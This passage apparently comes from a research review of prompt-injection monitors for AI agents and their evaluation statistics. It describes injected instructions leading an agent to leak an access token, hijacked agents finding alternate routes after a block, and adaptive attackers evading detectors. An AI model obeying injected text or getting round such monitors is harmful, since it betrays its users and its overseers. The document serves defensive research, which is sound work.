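In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, none of the four fixed attacks succeeded against any of the four agents when AttriGuard was running. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 67.39 per cent of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard and 57.61 per cent without it. The increase may come from an added instruction to make independent tool calls together. The Llama 3.3 70B agent's completion rate fell from 59.78 to 54.35 per cent overall, and by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's inconsistency over long tasks. If the model chooses a different call in the second run for no particular reason, AttriGuard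 blocks a legitimate action.

AttriGuard's developers also tested MELON. With Llama, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 15.48 to 10.46 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests of MELON with the same model, the rate fell from 28.50 to 1.27 per cent, but the two tests used different sets of attacks. When attackers could revise their injections, 50 of 61 attacks succeeded against a Gemini agent with MELON, compared with 4 of 61 with AttriGuard at a stricter setting. That gap is large, though AttriGuard's developers measured it themselves.

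### Comparing the request with each tool result

MELON and AttriGuard flag a tool call without identifying the text behind it. CausalArmor also identifies the tool result responsible. It acts only when the agent proposes a "privileged" action, such as sending, writing or executing something. A smaller model then calculates how likely the action is with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. For any part X of the context, the influence on action a is

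influence(X) = [log P(a | context) − log P(a | context without X)] / length of a

This is Drop for a larger piece of text, divided by the number of tokens in the action. CausalArmor flags a tool result S if

influence(S) > influence(request) − τ

The operator chooses τ, and raising it makes CausalArmor flag more results. At the default of 0, CausalArmor flags a result only if the result influences the action more than the request does. A language model then removes instructions from the flagged result. CausalArmor also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that result, because the reasoning may repeat the attacker's instruction. The agent then chooses an action again.

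At step 4 of the GitLab run, the page with the outsider's comment should influence the agent's action more than the request for a summary does, so CausalArmor would flag the page and clean it. If CausalArmor waited until step 5, the script's output would probably also have more influence than the request, because the output supplies the token.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on 115 retail tasks from the DoomArena benchmark, where an attacker reads the conversation and adapts the injection to it. With a Gemini 3 Pro agent, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87 to 3.65 per cent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 73.57 to 70.96 per cent. PiGuard, a trained classifier, reduced attack success to 5.57 per cent but lowered task completion to 55.13 per cent.

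Hiding the agent's reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 1.75 per cent to 0.29 per cent, averaged over all of Kim and colleagues' tests.

### Extra computation and timing

MELON, AttriGuard and CausalArmor can all stop an action before it executes. The table compares what they require.

| Method | What it changes | Sign of an attack | Extra computation | What the alarm identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
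| MELON | Replaces the user's request | The same tool call appears | About twice the model calls | Tool call |
| AttriGuard | Weakens commands in tool outputs | The tool call disappears | About three times the running time | Tool call |
| CausalArmor | Removes the request, then each tool result | A result outweighs the request | 1.38 times the running time on ordinary DoomArena tasks | Tool result |

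The running times aren't directly comparable because they come from different agents and tasks, but He et al. measured both AttriGuard and MELON during an attack. With Gemini, a run took 11.5 seconds without a monitor, 16.6 with MELON and 32.4 with AttriGuard. With Llama, it took 14.2, 29.5 and 41.2 seconds. CausalArmor saves time by ignoring actions such as searching and reading, and by scoring all versions of the context in one batch.

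AgentDoG's attribution method calculates one likelihood for each component and two more for each sentence it examines, so a run with 30 components and 40 examined sentences would take about 110 calculations. In principle, an operator could run the method before an action executes, since the formulas use only what came before the action. But Qian and colleagues designed it for completed runs, and it has no threshold for raising an alarm.

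### Influence that the user intended

If a user asks an agent to copy a long passage from a report into an email, most of the email's text will come from the report. Removing the report could change the action more than removing the user's request, and CausalArmor would then flag a harmless report. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about this problem, in which a causal signal makes legitimate tool use look like an attack. The mistake should do less damage with CausalArmor than with a monitor that blocks the email, provided the cleaning step leaves the passage intact.

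Requests to follow a README or a to-do list are also a problem for attribution. He et al. exclude cases where the user lets the action depend entirely on text that an attacker can edit. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for this reason or because the attack needed no tool call. Attribution can still lead an investigator to the README instruction that made the agent run a harmful script, but an instruction to install the right package would score just as high.

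## How much do the reported detection scores prove?

The headline scores of the four main systems range from 79.6 per cent for AgentSentinel to 99.1 per cent for WebSentinel. Each score measures something different, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

| System | One case is | Test set | Headline metric | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | A webpage | 3,698 contaminated and 1,252 clean pages | Accuracy averaged over ten categories, 99.1% | Where the page came from |
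| AgentSentinel | An attack scenario | 60 attacks, no ordinary work | Defence success rate, 79.6% | Every scenario is an attack by design |
| ShieldAgent | A recorded run, checked against policies | About 3,110 runs, half of them safe | Accuracy, 90.4% and 91.7% for two attacks | Attacks aimed at a chosen policy, then human review |
| AgentDoG | A complete run | 500 runs, half of them safe | Accuracy, 92.8% | Votes of four language models, with human checks |

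The tasks also differ in difficulty. AgentSentinel must block the right operation while the agent is working, using only the evidence available so far. AgentDoG analyzes the record of a finished run, and WebSentinel doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

### One detector, two scores

Scores can be hard to compare even when two tests use the same detector and the same attack. GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of EIA attacks (planted form fields) in screenshots when Liu and colleagues tested it for WAInjectBench, but 85 per cent when Wang and colleagues tested it alongside WebSentinel. The two sets of pages are very different. Liu and colleagues left out EIA texts that contain no explicit instruction, because those don't change the screenshot. Wang and colleagues' set is five times larger and probably includes many pages where the attack is nearly invisible.

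PromptArmor, which prompts a model to find injections in text, shows a similar gap on the WASP attack. With GPT-4o as the detector in both tests, it missed 39 per cent of 84 planted comments and issues in WAInjectBench but 8 per cent of 84 WASP pages in Wang and colleagues' test. WAInjectBench supplies only the text of the comment or issue, while Wang and colleagues' test supplies the whole page.

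An average over several attacks also depends on how many cases of each attack the benchmark contains. PromptArmor caught 27.7 per cent of all 991 malicious text segments in WAInjectBench. It caught 46 per cent of the 601 segments with explicit instructions, and 71 per cent of the 385 that remain when the Pop-up attack is also excluded. All three figures come from the same verdicts. Someone who wants to know how PromptArmor would do on their own site needs its detection rate for each attack and some idea of which attacks to expect.

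### When attacks are rare

About three quarters of the pages in WebSentinel's test were contaminated, which is far more than any agent is likely to encounter. This raises the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. If π is the share of pages that are contaminated, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Wang and colleagues' results, pooled over all the pages, imply a recall of about 98.9 per cent and a false positive rate of about 0.7 per cent (9 of the 1,252 clean pages). The table applies these rates to 100,000 pages.

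| Contaminated pages | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4, as in the test | 73,900 | 180 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 710 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 720 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 720 | 0.1% |

When 1 page in 1,000 is contaminated, roughly seven out of eight alarms are false, even though the monitor performs as well as it did in the test. An alarm raises the probability that the page is contaminated from 0.1 to 12 per cent, which is reason to look more closely at the page but doesn't prove an attack.

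The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption and may be too high. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 1 injection per 100,000 URLs in a public web crawl. However, their search may have missed some, and a public crawl doesn't cover inboxes or private projects. An attacker targeting a particular agent would also plant text where that agent is likely to read it. So an agent could face a much higher rate than the web average, and the rate probably varies a lot between uses.

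False alarms also add up over a run. If a run covers n clean pages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

At WebSentinel's pooled false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across 50 clean pages is about 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues make the same calculation for the parts of a single page. Their combined text detector, which raises an alarm if any of several detectors does, flagged 2.5 per cent of clean comments and issues. With an average of 6.7 of these on a page, it would flag about 15.5 per cent of clean pages.

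Both calculations probably overstate the number of runs or pages affected, because false alarms tend to cluster. A monitor that wrongly flags one site's login form may do so every time and rarely flag anything elsewhere. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they affect fewer users, some of whom might find the agent unusable on a site they need.

The pooled false positive rate may understate how often WebSentinel raises false alarms. More than half of the clean pages (712) are the ones the WebInject attack started from. These average fewer than one pop-up or form each, so WebSentinel had little to flag. It raised two false alarms on them and seven on the other 540 clean pages, where the rate was therefore 1.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 clean pages is nearly half.

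### What 76 or 84 pages can show

WebSentinel flagged 1 of the 76 clean pages from Mind2Web and missed none of the 84 WASP pages. Reporting these results in a table as error rates of 0.013 and 0.000 makes them look more precise than they are.

If WebSentinel's true miss rate on pages like the WASP ones is p, its chance of missing none of 84 is (1 − p)⁸⁴. This falls to 2.5 per cent when p is 4.3 per cent, so the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from 0 to 4.3 per cent. A monitor that misses one page in 25 could therefore still get a perfect score. For the one false alarm in 76 pages, the interval runs from 0.03 to 7.1 per cent. A false alarm rate of 0.03 per cent would be excellent, but 7.1 per cent would make the monitor hard to use.

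Pooling the clean pages narrows the estimate of the false-alarm rate to about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent, based on nine false alarms in 1,252 pages. But if 1 page in 1,000 is contaminated, the share of alarms that are real could still be anywhere from 7 to 23 per cent.

WAInjectBench reports that PromptArmor detected 60.7 per cent of the 84 WASP segments, with a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 71 per cent. In a separate experiment on the same attack, the paper gives PromptArmor a starting figure of 70.2 per cent, which is eight segments more, and doesn't explain the difference. It's easy to find papers that report differences of this size between two detectors, and they often claim that one detector is better.

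These confidence intervals also assume that the cases are independent, and many aren't. The 496 EIA screenshots in WAInjectBench come from 62 texts, each inserted in eight places. If a detector recognises one text wherever it appears, its eight successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. The intervals don't account for the difference between the test pages and the pages an agent will visit, which is often the larger source of error.

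### Attacks that the detector wasn't trained on

WAInjectBench tests this difference directly. Liu and colleagues compared twelve detectors, including some that combine several detectors, on text segments and images from six attacks on web agents. Some of the researchers also worked on WebSentinel, a later detector that isn't among the twelve.

The default versions of the trained detectors were not trained on attacks against web agents. PromptArmor, which needs no training, was the best single text detector, followed by DataSentinel, which detected 18.2 per cent of the segments. Combining the text detectors raised the detection rate only from 27.7 to 30.8 per cent, so they mostly missed the same segments. Text and image detectors complemented each other better. For example, PromptArmor detected about 1 per cent of the Pop-up texts, but GPT-4o detected 75 per cent of the screenshots containing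 those pop-ups.

A detector trained on attacks against web agents can look successful if it is tested only on the kind of attack it was trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of half of the WASP segments. It caught 90 per cent of the remaining WASP segments but none of the segments from any other attack.

This is also a reason for caution about WebSentinel, whose segment types match the five attacks in its test. It isn't a strong reason, because WebSentinel wasn't trained on those attacks.

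### AgentDoG on runs it hadn't been trained for

AgentDoG was trained on runs in which language models simulated the tools' outputs. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested it on runs from a working agent. They ran the open-source assistant OpenClaw on tasks from AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour in agents that use computers, and had each monitor judge the records.

The published percentages imply 263 runs for each of the four models that powered OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, 195 of those runs were unsafe. The table gives the results for these runs as percentages. The accuracies are published, and most of the other figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs caught and the share of safe runs passed, so it doesn't depend on how many runs are unsafe.

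| Monitor | FNR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99.0 | 1.5 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| AgentDoG (7B) | 39.5 | 22.1 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG (8B) | 41.0 | 20.6 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 57.4 | 74.1 | 63.9 |
| BraveGuard, average of three | 9.1 | 42.2 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| A monitor that flags everything | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.0 |

On ATBench, the two AgentDoG models missed 4.4 and 1.6 per cent of the unsafe runs. Here they missed about 40 per cent, while their false positive rates barely changed. This suggests they were worse at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, not just less likely to raise alarms, which fits the suspicion that familiar patterns raised their ATBench scores. Feng and colleagues didn't test the 4-billion-parameter model, AgentDoG's most accurate on ATBench, or the newer *AgentDoG 1.5*.

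Detection rates also depended heavily on the agent's model. On tasks from the same benchmark, AgentDoG's 7-billion-parameter version caught 81 per cent of the unsafe runs when Gemini 3.1 Pro powered OpenClaw and 55 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A monitor's score with one agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with another.

BraveGuard is Feng and colleagues' own method for training guard models. A language model searches recent research for ways agents fail and sorts them into risks and attack methods. It uses these to write tasks, 7,308 in all. OpenClaw carries out the tasks, and the records are labelled safe or unsafe and used as training data. The guard model's mistakes on held-out records then determine which tasks to add in the next round.

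Feng and colleagues' headline result is that accuracy rose from 38.79 to 82.38 per cent. The first figure is an average over seven existing guard models, including two versions of AgentDoG, and the second is an average over three models trained with BraveGuard, so this is not a before-and-after comparison of the same set of models. Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters does allow that comparison, and its accuracy rose even more, from 26.24 to 83.65 per cent.

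Much of that rise comes from how the test is built. About three quarters of the runs are unsafe, so a monitor that flags everything scores 74.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4 did no better. Qwen3Guard originally flagged almost nothing, which scores poorly on this test. After training, it caught 178 of the 195 unsafe runs but also flagged 26 of the 68 safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, a fairer measure of what it learned, still rose substantially, from 50 to 77 per cent. By that measure, BraveGuard's average lead over the AgentDoG models shrinks from about 18 points to 5.

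With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 244 of the 263 runs were unsafe. A monitor that flagged every run would have been 92.8 per cent accurate, with an F1 of 0.96. Every monitor in the study scored lower on both measures.

BraveGuard also had an advantage, since its models trained on OpenClaw records and AgentDoG's didn't. Feng and several of the other researchers also created AgentHazard, though they kept its tasks out of the training data. On ATBench, where the format favours AgentDoG, one BraveGuard model scored 86.4 per cent accuracy, against 87.4 and 87.6 per cent for the two AgentDoG models. That gap is smaller than the one by which AgentDoG trailed on AgentHazard. Training on real agent runs may therefore transfer better, but AgentHazard may also just be harder.

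AgentSentinel also did worse in Joos and Pradel's outside test than in the original one. Although the testers in both cases had a competing monitor of their own, their results deserve more weight than a developer's test of its own system, at least where the testers publish enough detail for others to find problems like the ones above.

### Good verdicts that change little

A monitor can also judge actions well and still have little effect on what an agent does. *OSGuard* tests both the judgments and their effect. Its first part has 324 single actions, which a guardrail must classify as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Its second part has 45 full computer tasks.

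None of the full tasks involves an attacker. The user's request is ordinary, but the computer contains something the agent could damage by taking a shortcut. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites. Clearing everything would complete the task but also delete history the user wanted to keep. A program checks the computer afterwards, so the outcome doesn't depend on a language model's rating.

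The best guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9 per cent of the single actions correctly. When it checked every action of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on the full tasks, the results hardly changed:

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped after repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 28 | 17 | – |
| With guardrail | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. With so few changes, the experiment can't establish whether the guardrail helps, though it does rule out a large benefit on these tasks.

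The single-action score is an average over 324 actions, which hides the guardrails' low accuracy on actions from the risky tasks. The four guardrails tested were between 43 and 57 per cent accurate on those 58 actions. Gemini got all 49 actions from normal runs right, but the correct answer for each was "allowed", so a guardrail that allowed everything would have matched it. The remaining actions were more obvious cases, including many where another model had been asked to propose something unsafe. Actions in the full tasks are harder to judge because the dangerous one usually looks like progress, and the guardrail has to notice what else it would affect.

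With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction, the task-alignment monitor, labelled only 21 per cent of unsafe actions as unsafe, compared with 48 per cent for the same model with a simpler prompt. It would still have blocked some of the rest, because OSGuard's guardrails also block actions labelled unrelated. OSGuard tested none of the four main systems, and its tasks contain no injected instructions, so the results don't measure how well any monitor detects injections. They do show why a score on isolated actions can't replace a test of the whole agent.

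### Attackers who adapt

Most of the scores in this field are averages over a fixed set of attacks, usually written before the monitor existed. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can try other attacks and keep using whatever works.

Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of attacks. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting past it at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real attempts aren't independent, which could help either side. A monitor that reliably recognises a type of attack will catch every variation of it, while an attacker who learns from each failure will need far fewer than 100 attempts. A fixed test can't distinguish between these cases, because the monitor would score 99 per cent in both.

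In published tests, detection generally gets worse when attackers can adapt. In WAInjectBench, PromptArmor's detection rate on WASP fell from 70.2 to 35.7 per cent.

A good result in an adaptive test proves more when the testers try harder to beat the monitor. WebSentinel's miss rate rose only to 2.0 per cent in such a test, but Wang and colleagues used just one of their five attacks, limited it to 20 rounds of optimisation and judged only the agent's next action. If the test had 50 pages, as the published rates suggest, the confidence interval for the miss rate extends to about 11 per cent. The result is encouraging for attacks of that strength, but a determined criminal or a better attacking model could succeed more often, and the test would need repeating as attacking models improve.

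Detection rates can also understate how much a monitor helps. Wang and colleagues found that injections optimised against WebSentinel were less effective at controlling the agent, and they suggest that text has to become less harmful to pass the checks. If so, a monitor can protect the agent from some attacks it fails to detect. Evaluations should therefore measure how often attacks succeed, as well as how often the monitor misses them.

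### What a sound evaluation should report

Papers should first report the number of cases behind every rate and how many of those cases are distinct. To claim a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a paper needs about 3,000 independent clean pages without a false alarm, more than twice as many as WebSentinel's test contains. Few papers in this field have test sets that large, but most could at least report confidence intervals.

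Papers should report the miss rate for each type of attack and the false alarm rate for each type of ordinary content. Developers could then calculate what share of alarms would be real at several plausible attack rates. Papers should also include the scores of a monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing. These are easy to compute and would have made the AgentHazard results much easier to interpret.

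Clean test cases need to be chosen as carefully as attacks. They should include both ordinary work and harmless material that resembles an attack, such as a README with instructions the user wants the agent to follow. For a monitor that runs continuously, the number of false alarms per completed task is a more useful measure than the number per page or action.

At least some of the test data should come from people who didn't help build the monitor, use a format it wasn't trained on, and cover several different agents. The labels should come from a source independent of the systems being compared. Language models that help label the cases shouldn't also be tested on them, as some were on ATBench.

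A monitor meant to prevent harm should also be tested with a working agent. Evaluators should report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without the monitor, and should check the files, accounts or messages themselves for damage. For adaptive attacks, they should specify what the attacker knows about the monitor, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how often at least one attempt succeeds.

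Joos and Pradel's test of AgentSentinel already meets several of these conditions, since it includes ordinary tasks and checks for the harm itself.

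## What happens after an alarm, and what does monitoring cost?

A false alarm can delay the agent by a few seconds or lose the user an entire task, depending on how the system responds. The table applies the main responses to the GitLab run, in which an outsider's comment leads the agent to post an access token.

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the segment | The agent never reads the comment and finishes the summary | The agent works from an incomplete page, perhaps without anyone noticing |
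| Warn the agent | The agent reads the comment but may ignore it | Little harm |
| Block the action | The token stays private, but the comment stays in the agent's context | The agent has to find another way or give up |
| End the process | The script stops, possibly halfway through | A legitimate job fails and may leave files incomplete |
| Ask the user | The user can refuse the post | The user loses time, and an unattended run waits |
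| Stop the run | The agent does no further harm but delivers no summary | The user loses the whole task |

Removing the segment gives the agent the best chance of finishing its task, because it never reads the attacker's instruction, but this response also depends most on locating the injection accurately. Wang and colleagues suggest that a website's owner or the agent could delete what WebSentinel flags, but they leave ways of restoring pages to future work and don't test whether agents can finish their tasks on the edited pages. Deleting a comment rarely breaks a page, but an agent can't complete a purchase if the checkout form is gone. False alarms are also hard to notice. If WebSentinel wrongly removed the feature request in issue 2, the user would get a summary with no sign that an issue was missing. Leaving a note in place of the deleted text would make such errors easier to notice.

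Blocking an action without explanation leaves the agent's context unchanged, so it may well choose the same action again. AgentSentinel and DeAction therefore explain their refusals. The explanation usually helps an agent that is still working for the user, but a hijacked agent might use it to look for another way to do the same harm. For example, if it can't post a token as a comment, it could put the token in the title of a new issue. The monitor therefore has to check the replacement action as strictly as the original.

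Asking the user works only if the question contains enough information. She has little reason to refuse "Allow the agent to comment on issue 2?" unless the question also shows her the token and the outsider's instruction. The number of questions matters too. DeAction flagged 15.9 per cent of steps on ordinary tasks. If every flag went to the user, she would be interrupted about three times in a 20-step task, and many people would probably start approving without reading.

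Stopping the run makes sense when there is strong evidence that the agent is following an attacker, since every later action is suspect. But stopping doesn't undo earlier steps. An agent stopped halfway through planning a trip may have paid for the flights but not the hotel, so the user needs a list of what it has already done.

### Time and model calls

Monitoring takes time and model calls even when nothing is wrong. The figures below come from different models, hardware and tasks, so they show only the rough scale and can't be used to rank the monitors. Cells with two figures show the memory attack and the webpage attack in ShieldAgent's benchmark.

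| Monitor | What one check covers | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full policy | Benchmark sample | 1 / 1 | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| ShieldAgent | Benchmark sample | 9.5 / 11.2 | 31.1 / 33.8 |
| GuardAgent | Benchmark sample | 13.6 / 14.8 | 62.3 / 58.7 |
| GPT-4o, rule by rule | Benchmark sample | 27.1 / 31.5 | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| AgentSentinel | Tool call | 2.8 | Not published |
| WebSentinel | Webpage | About 2 to 31 | Not published |
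| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | Completed run | 1 | About 8 to 10.5 |

(The figures for WebSentinel's calls and AgentDoG 1.5's time are calculations from other published numbers, explained below.)

ShieldAgent takes about five times as long as a single prompt containing the whole policy, and it is 16 to 17 percentage points more accurate. Its call count includes only calls to closed models such as GPT-4o, and omits the two small models it runs itself to search the run's history and answer yes-or-no questions.

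Each sample in this benchmark seems to be a recorded run. When ShieldAgent monitors a running agent, it checks every action. The delay this causes is unpublished, although the online results are captioned as including an average time. If each check took 32 seconds, a 20-action task would take almost 11 minutes longer.

The number of model calls WebSentinel makes depends heavily on the page. It uses one call to look for pop-ups and, judging by its description, one more for each segment it extracts. A discussion page with 30 segments therefore needs about 31 calls, while most of the clean WebInject pages need only one or two. The calls for different segments could run at the same time, and then a crowded page would increase the bill more than the delay.

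When WebSentinel did not prune the page before each call, it used 11 times as many tokens and took 6.3 times as long on EIA pages. Wang and colleagues report these figures only as ratios, so the actual delay is unknown. An operator could also reduce the number of checks by letting many users' agents share one verdict until the page changes.

Hu and colleagues evaluate AgentSentinel's efficiency as a real-time defence, but they report the number of queries instead of the delay in seconds because, they say, varying network delays made accurate timing difficult. The auditor sent 1,495 queries to its language model over 60 tasks, or about 25 per task, roughly three times as many as the version without system tracing sent. If each query took two seconds, which is only a guess, the queries would add about 50 seconds to an average task.

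AgentSentinel's stored approvals make queries shorter as well as fewer. They removed 84 per cent of file events and 61 per cent of network events from the records sent to the auditor. A count of queries can't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that AgentSentinel detects in real time. The only firm limit is the 110-second cap on auditing each process.

### A guardrail that holds only the final reply

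Checking a run only once, at the end, avoids most of this overhead. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes an online guardrail for OpenClaw that does this. While the agent runs, a proxy records the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. When the agent has drafted its final reply, the guardrail holds the draft and sends it to AgentDoG 1.5 with the record for a verdict. The guardrail releases the reply if the verdict is "safe" and blocks it otherwise. A dashboard lets operators trace the decision back to events in the run.

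The developers chose this point partly for speed, since a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls. They also found that agent frameworks differ in where they let outside software intervene, but that the popular ones all allow it just before the final reply.

The guardrail doesn't hold tool calls before they run, so it acts too late to prevent a payment, a deleted file, a sent email or installed malware. In the GitLab run, the token was already public, so a correct verdict would only have withheld an accurate summary. The paper describes the guardrail as intercepting unsafe actions, but its limitations section states that the guardrail can't prevent harm from earlier actions. The paper recommends adding checks before selected tool calls, limits on permissions and human approval for high-risk actions.

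The guardrail can prevent harm that the reply would cause, such as disclosing private content or the agent's hidden instructions. The developers tested it only on cases they judged preventable at the reply stage. They used one category from AgentHazard, the theft of hidden prompts and similar information. They kept 35 cases from CIK-Bench, a set of attacks on personal agents, because many of the others cause harm before the reply. The table shows how many unsafe replies reached the user.

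| Test | Cases | No guardrail | Qwen3Guard (4B) | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8B) | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AgentHazard | 260 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 76 | 70 |
| CIK-Bench | 35 | 33 | 32 | 14 | 30 | 15 |

AgentDoG 1.5 has a clear advantage only on AgentHazard, and even there the larger model let through almost two thirds of the unsafe replies. Llama Guard 3 did about as well on the other two tests, which makes sense because these tests depend on whether the final message is harmful, and chat filters are trained to judge that.

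The ClawSafety result may also overstate the protection. A reply in that test counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action, and blocking that reply counts as preventing the harm. But if the agent has already sent the money, blocking the reply doesn't recover the money and may keep the user from finding out.

The results also include no false alarm rate, which is a more basic problem because a guardrail that blocked every reply would score perfectly in all three tests. On the enlarged ATBench, the 4B model flagged 35.4 per cent of safe runs. At a similar rate in ordinary use, the guardrail would block about a third of legitimate replies after users had waited for the agent to finish.

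*AgentDoG 1.5* emphasises that its guardrail produces the first token in less than a second, but the verdict apparently comes at the end of the output, after a written analysis. The 4B version's output averages 377 to 493 tokens, at about 0.021 seconds each, so the full answer takes about 8 to 10.5 seconds. The 0.8B version needs roughly 5 seconds and Llama Guard 3 about 0.1. Ten seconds adds little to a task that takes several minutes, but a user would notice it after a quick question.

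### Monitors in Chrome and Claude

Google and Anthropic both check their browser agents' actions before they run, but the two checks work from different evidence.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. After the agent plans an action, the critic decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes the action, the agent receives feedback and plans again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

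The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and none of the page's unfiltered text, so an attacker can't use a page to give it instructions directly. On GitLab, the outsider's comment would never reach the critic, which could reject the post in step 5 because a summary doesn't require posting anything. But if the user has asked the agent to reply to issue 2, the critic would need the text of the reply to notice the token, and Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata includes that text.

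Chrome's other defenses include a classifier that checks each page for injections while the agent's model works out what to do. Running the two in parallel saves time. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. This restriction wouldn't stop the GitLab leak, because the attacker's comment and the user's project are on the same site.

Chrome also has the agent ask the user before taking certain steps, including making payments, sending messages, signing in with a saved password and opening banking sites. These confirmations can protect the user even if every monitor misses the attack, provided that Chrome or the agent recognises the step as sensitive. Parker gives no miss rate, false alarm rate or delay for any of the layers.

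Anthropic's browser agent previously needed the user's approval for every action. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier can now approve actions instead. It reviews steps such as opening a new website or entering text, and blocks those that don't match the user's request. Anthropic also trains detectors called probes to scan what the agent reads. When a probe raises an alarm, Claude still gets the text, with a warning to treat it with suspicion and check with the user if necessary.

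According to Anthropic's help pages, its action check can use the latest screenshot. This should make it better than Google's critic at judging a click, since the screenshot shows the button's label. But the screenshot may also contain the attacker's text. Using screenshots also reduces privacy, because Anthropic can keep a copy.

Anthropic publishes more results than Google. It reported that its safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent in tests for the 2025 pilot. Its newest models later resisted every attack in the evaluation developed for the pilot, even without monitors, so Anthropic replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional testers. The table gives the success rates of the new attacks in per cent, counting only those that the agent encountered.

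| Agent's model | Without monitors | With monitors | Monitors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 16.7 | Probes available in November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 0 | Current probes and action classifier |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3 | Current probes and action classifier |

The older probes barely helped. They may have missed most of the attacks, or Claude may have followed the instructions despite the warnings, and the published rates don't distinguish these cases. Much of the later improvement came from the model, since Opus 5 without monitors did far better than Opus 4.5 with them. The current probes and the classifier together eliminated the remaining successful attacks against Opus 5, but Anthropic doesn't report how well either works alone. It describes the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 as low in severity.

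Anthropic also leaves out the number of attacks, so the zero is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another success rate of zero, from the model's system card, across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.8 per cent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

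The rate at which the classifier blocks harmless actions and the time each check takes are also undisclosed. False blocks and delays affect users far more often than attacks do, because the classifier runs all day on ordinary tasks.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have solved prompt injection. In an earlier post on browser defences, Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

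### When a second monitor helps

Anthropic and Google both use several monitors, on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. How far this works depends on how much their errors overlap. If either of two monitors, A and B, can stop the run, then

attacks missed = A's miss rate × share of A's misses that B also misses

false alarms = A's rate + B's rate − rate at which both raise one

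Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary actions. The table gives the results for 1,000 attacks and 10,000 ordinary actions, assuming the monitors' errors are independent unless noted otherwise.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 500 |
| Either can stop the run | 10 | 975 |
| Either can stop the run, and B misses half of what A misses | 50 | 975 |
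| Either can stop the run, and B misses everything A misses | 100 | 975 |
| Both must raise an alarm | 190 | 25 |

In the fourth arrangement, the second monitor nearly doubles the false alarms and catches no additional attacks. The text detectors in WAInjectBench came close to this because they mostly missed the same attacks.

Monitors are more likely to make different errors when they work from different evidence. WebSentinel can find the outsider's comment but would miss an instruction printed by the diagnostic script. A check of actions against the user's request could still catch the resulting post. Chrome's page classifier and its critic should also complement each other, because wording that gets past the classifier never reaches the critic directly. A model given the same page under two different prompts will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

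Not every monitor needs the power to stop the run. An operator can let a monitor with more false alarms warn the agent or trigger a closer check, and allow only a more precise one to block. Running the slower check only on flagged actions can also save a lot of time. Suppose a quick check takes 0.1 seconds and flags 10 per cent of actions, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking then takes 3.1 seconds per action on average, instead of the 30 seconds needed to check every action carefully.

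DeAction similarly analyses only the actions that fail its fast check. As the last row of the table shows, an attack succeeds if either check passes it, so the fast check needs a very low miss rate. Its false alarms only add the time taken by the second check.
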